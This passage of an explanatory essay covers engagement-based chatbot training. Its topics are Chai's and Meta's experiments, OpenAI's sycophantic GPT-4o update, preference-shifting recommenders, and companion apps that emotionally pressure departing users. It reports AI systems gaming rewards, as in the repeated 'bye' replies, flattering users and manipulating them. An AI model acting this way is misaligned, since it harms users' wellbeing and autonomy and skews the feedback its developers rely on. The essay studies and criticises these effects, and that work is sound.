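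The company took its labels from what users did instead of paying raters. Under the main rule, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and as bad if not. With K = 1, every reply in a conversation counts as good except the last. The researchers also tried K = 2, 4 and 8, and found that 2 worked best.

Under a different label, a reply counted as good if the user didn't press the retry button, which generates another reply to the same message. The researchers also tried star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies.

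A reward model, built on the language model GPT-2, then learned to predict the label from the recent conversation and a candidate reply. On the live app, GPT-J generated four candidate replies, and the company used the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection). This could make any particular reply at most four times as likely as it was with GPT-J alone.

The company compared users who got selected replies with users who got GPT-J's first attempt, usually over twelve hours. With 24 million labelled replies, the "continues" label made conversations about 50% longer. Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, whereas a reward model ten times larger added only 5. That favours companies with busy apps, which collect more labels through ordinary use. Choosing among sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations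 by roughly another 14% but required four times as much computing. An extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

Star ratings were much less useful for lengthening conversations. Users gave the top rating 84% of the time, so the ratings contained little information about which replies were better. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no detectable effect on conversation length.

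#### The 30-day comparison

A twelve-hour test can't show whether people come back, so the company ran a 30-day test on separate groups of new users. Each group got replies chosen by one of three reward models, except for a control group, which got replies without any selection. The changes below are relative to the control group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
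|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The "continues" label lengthened conversations most but raised retention least. Irvine and colleagues give only relative changes in retention, but if 100 of every 1,000 new users would still have been active on day 30 without any selection, the "continues" label would have raised that to 112, the "not retried" label to 125, and the two together to 130. The difference between 112 and 125 is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real, but the difference between 125 and 130 could easily be due to chance.

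The retention advantage also kept growing during the month in all three groups, so the selected replies did more than make a good first impression.

One plausible reason the retry label does so much better is that people continue conversations for bad reasons as well as good ones. A user whose chatbot has misunderstood them may type a correction, which counts as continuing. A user who retries a reply and then carries on has also continued, so the "continues" label alone can count the rejected reply as a success. Adding the retry condition removes those cases. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups.

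The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the impulsive self can prolong a session but the thoughtful self decides whether to come back. But it is a mild version of the problem. Selecting replies with Chai's "continues" label still brought more people back than no selection did, so it must have picked some replies that people were glad to get. Choosing among only four candidates per turn is also fairly weak optimisation, and stronger optimisation might have given a different result.

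Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they returned, but not whether they were better off. Retention data can't show this. A user who returns on day 30 because the chats are fun looks the same in the data as one who returns because they have stopped seeing their friends.

### Meta's model of hearts

Meta chose hearts from users as its training signal. People who use its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these hearts and then tested it on live traffic.

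Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. Meta chose hearts as a training signal partly because they were associated with people coming back. Users whose share of hearted replies on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product probably both send hearts and return to it.

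The researchers took a million replies, chosen so that a tenth of them had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which ones. The model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its predictions of the rise or fall in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it tended to give refusals lower scores even when the chatbot was right to refuse.

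The reinforcement learning started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's own language model. In each round the researchers used best-of-N selection with four candidates, then trained the model to produce more replies like the ones selected, with the usual drift penalty. Unlike Chai's selection, this changed the model's weights. Of the three rewards, helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the resulting models then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

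| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies to test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users did send more hearts after the training. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million replies. The smaller increase is quite uncertain and could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are the main uses of a companion app.

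The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues describe it as a 16% decline for the model with the largest weight on hearts, but the zero point of a score like this is arbitrary, so percentages don't mean much. The difference between scores is meaningful because a formula can convert it into a preference. A difference of 0.25 means that a rater would choose the original model's reply about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss on average, although a few replies could be much worse.

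The most revealing change was in how the chatbot ended its replies. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions (such as "How can I help you further?") as the original, and said goodbye more often. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the model with the largest weight on hearts said "bye" and repeated it after every later message.

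The cause was in the training data. People often give a heart as a friendly way to close a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy then produced farewells in conversations that nobody was trying to end. Even if every extra heart had come from a farewell, the model would have said "bye" more than 70 extra times for each extra heart. This happened in a real product, and a streamer's model could make the same mistake with farewell gifts.

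Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. They limited it by choosing a smaller weight, and the model with a weight of 0.1 didn't repeat its goodbyes, although it said "bye" almost three times as often as the original model. They also suggest counting the hearts reward only when a reply is helpful enough, so that the model would be rewarded for a goodbye only where it made sense.

### What each signal does to a goodbye

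Chai's and Meta's experiments reward opposite behaviour at the end of a conversation. Suppose the chatbot wishes the sleepless student luck in her exam and tells her to go to bed, and she does. Chai's "continues" rule gives that reply a bad label because she sent nothing after it, even if she enjoyed the conversation and slept well. Meta's approach favours the same reply, because warm closing messages tend to attract hearts.

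If the chatbot asks her what she's most worried about and she stays for another hour, Chai's rule labels the question as good. Meta's data most likely shows no heart for it, as with 99.9% of replies.

Training a model on a signal that people give when they leave teaches it to say goodbye, while training it on whether they continue rewards whatever keeps them talking. Neither signal depends on whether the student should be in bed. Meta's training happened to favour the right answer for her, but it also led the chatbot to say goodbye to someone who had just said hello.

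The evidence for Meta's half of this comparison is better, because Han and colleagues counted the farewells and follow-up questions. Chai's experiment shows that its selected replies kept people talking, but not how. The replies may have told better stories, or they may have ended with questions more often. Even a bland question can prolong a chat, as an example from XiaoIce's designers shows. Some companion apps plead with users who try to leave, but a developer could have written that behaviour in by hand, so it doesn't show the effect of training on engagement.

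Combining the two signals wouldn't necessarily cancel out their faults. A model rewarded for both hearts and continued conversation might learn to say a loving goodbye and then ask another question to keep the user talking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025, companies outside the companion business were also trying to make chatbots more engaging. The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) reports that smaller companion companies were openly "optimizing for engagement", while OpenAI, Google and Meta were adding features to make their assistants friendlier or more personal. Character.AI and Chai users spent almost five times as many minutes a day in those apps as ChatGPT users did in theirs. This gap doesn't show the effect of training, since role-play naturally takes longer than asking a single question. Google told the Post that it was making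 its chatbot engaging by making it useful rather than by working on its personality. Micah Carroll, a Berkeley researcher who had studied the method on simulated users, had not expected it to become common practice at major labs so soon.

The best-documented failure was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week, and the update made it markedly sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a person's approval even when this makes it less accurate or useful, for instance by praising a bad plan or agreeing with a false belief. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also counts replies that exploit the quirks of human evaluators to seem better than they are. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled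 their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. This behaviour later came up in lawsuits against the company.

#### What the thumbs contributed

ChatGPT's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The April update added a reward based on these ratings to those OpenAI already used in training. The company still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

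The thumbs reward was not the only possible cause of the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

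An example with invented numbers, since OpenAI has not published its weights, shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with an obvious hole in it. A candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and predicted thumbs-up a weight of 0.6, the candid reply gets the higher total, 1.18 to 1.08. If another change to the training then reduces the effective weight of the primary reward to 0.7, the flattering reply leads by 0.90 to 0.88, and the model learns to flatter even though the weight on predicted thumbs-up has not changed.

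#### How the tests missed it

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs automatic tests and has experienced staff talk to the model. It also gives the model to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old version.

The automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of its release process. The trial with users also looked good, but this was weak reassurance because the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had just learned to win. Hearts alone could have misled Meta's researchers in the same way, because the model that kept saying "bye" scored highest on them. But the researchers also read the replies and had a separate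 helpfulness score, which fell.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. The company went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

#### What OpenAI changed

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

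OpenAI then announced changes to its release process. It was adding tests for sycophancy, and it promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give more weight to the judgment of staff who talk to the model, and to let volunteers try some updates early. These measures deal mainly with detecting another sycophantic model.

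The change most directly related to the reward appears in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback, and promises to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Chai's 30-day test gives some reason to look beyond the immediate response, since the label that did best within a session did worst over a month. But long-term signals are difficult to train on. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder for a reward model to predict than a heart, because it may have little to do with any particular reply. Retention would also be a poor measure of satisfaction here, because it counts users who return every day for flattery.

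## The incentive to change the audience

In Chai's and Meta's experiments, training changed what a chatbot said so that its users would respond more. Training could also increase those responses by changing the users. An induced preference shift is a change in what people want or do that a system causes by serving them. One example is a viewer who used to enjoy an AI streamer on Fridays and now feels restless on any evening without her.

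Personalisation adapts a system to tastes that people already have, rather than changing those tastes. A companion app is personalising if it tells more detective stories to a user who already loves them. If the user gradually loses interest in stories from anywhere else, the app has shifted a preference. Use goes up in both cases, so the logs may look identical. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system might go from adapting to people to slowly moving them toward commercially valuable preferences, and calls this "preference laundering".

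Arguments change what people want too, but a person can examine a reason and reject it, which is harder to do with a habit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, treat changes that come from good arguments or evidence as natural ones that a developer shouldn't try to prevent. (The border is blurry, since a fluent model can pick which true reasons to mention.)

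Reward hacking often involves a faulty measurement, but a preference shift can raise reward even when the measurement is accurate. Meta's chatbot collected extra hearts by saying "bye", which didn't require anyone's tastes to change. A viewer who has become attached to an AI entertainer watches for longer, and her minutes are recorded correctly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) make this point in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* about recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show someone. In such a shift, the user's preferences change while the formula that turns clicks into reward stays the same.

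### The argument and its premises

The worry that training would favour such shifts rests on a short argument:

1. The reward depends on how people respond.
2. What the system does can change how people respond later.
3. The training method credits those later responses to the earlier act.
4. So changing people can be the best policy.

It says "can" because the changed people must also bring in enough extra reward to cover the cost of changing them.

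Any system trained on audience signals satisfies the first premise by definition, though a developer can weaken it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests rewarding a social media feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions earns no reward. A reward model that a company never retrains works a little like this, because it predicts how people would have responded when the company collected the data. Once the company retrains it on fresh data, changes in users affect the reward again.

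Evidence for the second premise comes mostly from social media. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. It also cites a randomised trial before the 2018 US election, in which people who stopped using Facebook followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. These experiments show that a platform can affect people, but not that an algorithm can reliably steer them toward heavier use. The first measured expressed emotion rather than preferences, and the second removed the whole site, including contact with friends there.

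Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, whose truth depends on the training method. Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion is about the best policy, which training may never find. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise treats a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward in training, without implying that the system will behave that way.

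### The attached viewer

Suppose an AI streamer can follow one of two policies toward a viewer. Under the plain policy, the viewer watches for one hour a day. The hooking policy is more annoying at first, perhaps because the streamer keeps breaking off stories and promising to finish them the next day, so the viewer watches for only 0.8 hours on the first day. But the viewer becomes attached and watches for 1.5 hours on every later day. In a variant of this example, the attached viewer burns out after the tenth day and never returns.

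| Days counted | Plain policy | Hook, viewer stays attached | Hook, viewer quits after day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 15 | 15 | 21.8 | 14.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 44.3 | 14.3 |

A learner's horizon is the number of days it counts. The plain policy scores higher with a one-day horizon, but with a two-day horizon the hook scores higher, with 2.3 hours compared to 2 for the plain policy.

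Many training methods have no sharp cut-off and instead use a discount factor, like the γ that shares out credit for a gift. If each day counts g times as much as the day before and the viewer stays attached, the hook wins when

0.8 + 1.5g/(1 − g) > 1/(1 − g)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − g gives 0.8 + 0.7g > 1, so the hook is the better choice when g exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Even a learner that weights tomorrow's reward at only a third of today's does better by hooking the viewer.

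However, a developer may discount rewards per reply rather than per day. If the character makes 100 replies a day, a factor of 0.99 per reply makes tomorrow's reward worth about 37% of today's, which is enough for training to favor the hook. A factor of 0.98 makes it worth 13%, which is too little. If training stops counting rewards when the stream ends, tomorrow's reward is worth nothing at any discount factor.

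Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a simplified person with two possible states, original and changed, and an action that permanently moves the person from the first to the second. If the changed person yields a higher average reward per step than any policy could get from the original person, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. This is because the change lowers the reward only once, here by 0.2 hours on the first day, while the gain of half an hour comes every day.

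A longer horizon isn't always worse. In the version where the viewer burns out, the hook wins over ten days but loses over fifteen, because the longer count includes the days after she has left. Similarly, clickbait brings in a click now but reduces trust later, so a learner that counts only the next click will favour it, and one that counts further ahead may not. But Carroll and colleagues point out that lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait can also let the learner find slower strategies, such as building a compulsive habit. So a developer can't remove every incentive to influence people just by choosing the right horizon.

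### Incentives that selection reveals

Krueger and colleagues showed how training on immediate reward alone can fail to rule out the hook. They study auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the data it will later receive. For an audience, this includes changes in who is watching as well as in what each person wants. Suppose half of a streamer's viewers watch for 30 minutes and half for 90, for an average of 60. If the streamer drives away the 30-minute viewers, the average rises to 90 without anybody watching for longer.

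Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not act on it, for instance because its training ignores the future. They tested whether such incentives stay hidden, using a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. They trained their agents only on the current round's reward, so the agents should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

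The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The agents then often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent selection. Each agent's own training still took no account of future rewards. But an agent that tended to cooperate had usually cooperated in the previous round, so the score used for selection usually included the extra point. The same thing happened even when selection took place after every round.

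Rotating the learners through different copies of the game removed most of the effect, because a learner's cooperation then benefited whichever learner came next. But with ten learners and selection at every round, up to 20% of choices were still cooperative.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site, where a small neural network chose the top article for each visitor and predicted what they would click. Seeing a topic at the top always increased a visitor's interest in it, and visitors who liked the top article became more likely to use the site. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with ordinary training and 20 times with population-based training, which selected among 20 networks based on how accurately they predicted clicks.

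Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of visitor left. Networks with less than 60% accuracy caused less shift under selection than under ordinary training, so only the more accurate ones seem to have benefited from changing their audience. Rotating the networks, which had worked in the game, did not work well here.

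The researchers found that selection increased the shift, even though they had not changed the definition of success. The shift's presence alone proves nothing, because they had built some of it into the simulation.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used simulated users to compare a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. Each user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and tended to drift toward tastes that past recommendations suggested would be easier to satisfy. The researchers made users in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from users by moving their tastes there.

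They scored the items that users picked against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last set stands in for the tastes users would have had without a recommender.

| Tastes used to score the same items | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
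| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement by pushing nearly everyone's taste toward the same spot. Measured by people's original tastes, the items it led them to choose had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from what users had seen and chosen. The model predicted fairly well how tastes would shift under a recommender it had no data from, which suggests that a company could estimate the shift before releasing a new system. Penalising the shift during training also reduced it, but lowered engagement somewhat. However, the researchers gave the model either the correct rule for how tastes lead to choices or a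 somewhat wrong one, and real people may follow neither. They also say that they deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change tastes. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users' preferences.

#### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. They call tampering "learnable" if the system can influence a user's preferences and would gain reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide what the system intended.

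Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 political recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned a point for every click. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the recommender showed partisan users something from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule, in greatly simplified form, on studies of real social media users.

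The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward from each action. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their political side. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, even though each one reduced expected clicks by about 0.3 with the strongly left-wing user. For the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users who weren't included in its training. With the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, it recommended what they already liked.

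The comparison with a cruder recommender is harder to interpret. This one picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had the highest click rate. It earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly arrived at the tampering policy although a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. It also means that, in this simulation, a company would have lost little by giving up tampering. (The cruder recommender wasn't entirely innocent either, since about three of its ten random picks would have come from the opposing side.)

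These experiments show that standard training methods can find and use a way of changing people when a simulation contains one. Experiments with simulated users can't establish how often real audiences offer such an opportunity or how large the gain would be. The recommenders also chose from a fixed menu, whereas a language model can write any text. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models also learn to manipulate simulated users.

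### Does training on single replies avoid the problem?

The best objection to this argument is that chatbot companies mostly don't train this way. Meta's heart reactions and OpenAI's thumbs ratings score one reply at a time, and Chai's "continues" label looked only two messages ahead. None of these signals rewards a reply for what the user does a week later, so the third premise fails and the hook has no advantage.

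Long-horizon training is also hard to do well, because a single reply has little effect on whether a user is still there a month later. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues concede that good estimates of long-run value are probably difficult to get in practice, and that users and content keep changing while a company collects its data.

The objection is right about hooking people slowly, but it does not cover clickbait or flattery, which earn reward immediately and so need a horizon of only one step. A system can also change people by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that removing the incentive to change something protects it only if unplanned side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. The paper suggests that political beliefs might be fairly robust to such effects, because most people can think critically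 while others try to influence them in many directions. A lonely person's attachment to the one companion they talk to every night may be less robust.

A company can also train on single replies and still optimize for the long run, if the label it trains on covers later behavior. Suppose it trains a model to predict how many hours a user will spend with the chatbot in the 30 days after a given reply, and then always sends the reply with the highest prediction. In the example with the attached viewer, the hook's opening reply could score 44.3 against 30. The company then collects data from the new policy, retrains the predictor and repeats. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure, and that with accurate enough predictions it ends at the same policy as training for the long run directly. They say some people who build recommenders already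 know this. As before, accurate predictions are hard to make, and companies put filters between a prediction and what users see.

#### Choosing between versions

Comparing whole versions of a chatbot, as Chai did in its 30-day test, avoids much of the difficulty because nobody needs to work out which reply brought a user back. If 10% of new users normally remain after 30 days and a new version raises this to 11.2%, a test with about 10,000 users on each version would detect the difference four times out of five. A popular app can easily find that many users.

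A company that keeps choosing the version with higher retention runs the same kind of outer loop that revealed the hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' game.

But the selection pressure is much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, which selected among 20 networks every ten steps. A company that runs one 30-day test after another finishes about twelve in a year. Selection between versions also can't create a habit that makes people attached, only keep one that some version already has, perhaps as a side effect of training on hearts or longer chats. A company's AI is therefore more likely to pick up a few such habits than the kind of staged strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned.

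### When is a change of taste harmful?

Comedy also changes people. Someone who watches an absurd AI character for a month may start to find ordinary sitcoms slow, and will laugh at running jokes that mean nothing to a newcomer. A friend who takes you climbing may give you a new passion and make you less interested in television. Few people would want protection from either change, so changing someone's preferences can't be enough to condemn a system.

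Scores alone can't determine when a system should change what a person wants, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary people. Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, so he scores each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. If the recommender shows them anyway, he starts to believe them and scores each later step with them at 100 and each step without them at −100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone totals 30 and converting him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the total of the scores he gives at each step will convert him. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no rule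 based only on the scores can do both.

The underlying difficulty is deciding which of a person's judgements should count when that person changes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
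| The person at the start | Can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still permits clickbait and flattery |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
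| Every version, each of which must prefer the result to having no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Training on audience signals mostly follows the first answer, because people click, pay and stay according to what they want at the time. The last answer is the most cautious, but it still allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think that staying undecided would be worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. A friendship that leads someone to take up climbing would probably be acceptable too, because the person had nothing against climbing beforehand and is glad afterwards to have started.

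*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, considerations that the scores leave out. A comedian has an incentive to make people want more comedy, and someone who needs a climbing partner has an incentive to get a friend interested in climbing, but both do it openly. Someone who stays up to finish a story knows that a cliffhanger is keeping them awake. But if an AI companion has learned to sound hurt whenever a user mentions other plans, the user may stop making plans without noticing why.

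Some cases don't require choosing between the earlier and the later person, because both would rather the system left them alone. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which someone scores a step without influence at 5 and a step with it at 0. After the influence has changed them, they score a step without it at 25 and a step with it at 20. Yet over three steps, leaving them alone totals only 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The attached viewer could be in the same position. She watches for an hour and a half every day, and both she and the person she was last month would have preferred the plain policy.

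## Dependency

Dependency means use that a person finds hard to stop and that also displaces sleep, work or other relationships. The attached viewer who now watches the AI streamer for an hour and a half every day watches more than she did, but that alone doesn't make her dependent. Someone who chats with a companion for three hours a day but stops easily during exam week is a heavy user. Someone who would be sad to lose a companion is attached to it, which is often harmless. Someone who rehearses a difficult phone call with a chatbot and then makes the call is relying on it in a useful way, because the chat leads to a conversation with a person.

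Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, draw a similar line for people who turn to AI for emotional support. They define overreliance as reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens the person's ability to make decisions alone, and they record harm separately. In 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing pure role-play, they found behaviour associated with overreliance in 72 (63.2%) and visible harm in 12 (10.5%). Most conversations with a warning sign therefore contained no sign of harm. The harm figure is probably too low, though, because a user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot.

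A harder case is a man who can't leave his home, talks to a companion app for two hours every evening, and feels less lonely than he used to. If he used to spend those hours watching television, he isn't dependent, however upset he would be if the company shut down. If he has begun to ignore his sister's calls, or talks to the app until 4 a.m. and sleeps through the morning, he may well be dependent. If he has no sister and nobody else calls, the app has little to displace, and the only real test is whether he accepts human company when somebody offers it.

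Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, several of them because they couldn't afford therapy. They warn that apparent overreliance may reflect the failure or absence of other support. Even if the man feels less lonely, he may still be dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of companion users, called "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use.

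### What a reward would have to do

An engagement reward could teach a model to create dependency only if some replies make users more dependent than other replies do. Those replies would also have to score higher on the reward, and soon enough for the training method to attribute the reward to them. The developer's other rewards, such as a penalty for making users feel guilty, would have to be too weak to cancel this advantage.

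Training might also create dependency simply by making the companion better company. People would then use it more, and heavy use might crowd out other things, even though no individual reply would look manipulative.

Researchers have experimental evidence that some replies keep people chatting and that some styles of reply make people want a chatbot more. Most of this evidence concerns effects milder than dependency, and very little of it shows what any company's model learned from its reward signal.

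### When the user says goodbye

A reward for continued chatting conflicts most obviously with the user's own wishes when the user wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) describes his Harvard team's audit of 1,200 farewells on six real companion apps. The team had GPT-4o pose as a user and exchange four messages with a character, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and two people sorted the replies by hand.

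On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used some form of emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. (Counting Flourish, the overall share falls to 31%.)

The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the team had built. After each person said goodbye, the companion sent one of six replies at random, and the person could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit an app that sent it.

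| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the pressuring replies in the audit | Further chat (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
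| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The most effective was the hint, a one-line version of the cliffhanger. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a relationship. It made people more curious than a plain goodbye did, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after one of the tactics, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

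Under Chai's "continues" rule, which looks two messages ahead, a reward model would almost certainly learn to score the hint higher than a plain goodbye, because the hint drew an average of 3.6 messages and the goodbye drew 0.2. Adding retention to the reward might remove the needier lines, since people said those would make them quit. It might not remove the hint, which people minded no more than a neutral goodbye. However, they gave that rating after reading one message from a fictional company, and the hint may irritate them much more when it is repeated over many evenings.

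These experiments show a behaviour that a reward for continued chatting would favour. They don't show dependency, because an extra 80 seconds on one occasion is too little to displace anything else in a person's life. They also don't show that such a reward produced the behaviour. Chai is the only app in the audit whose operators have published experiments with a continuation reward, and it had the lowest rate of the behaviour among the five apps. This is weak evidence against that reward being the main cause, since Chai may have changed its training after 2023 and the apps offer different characters.

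### Does a month of use make people dependent?

To study longer-term effects on people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

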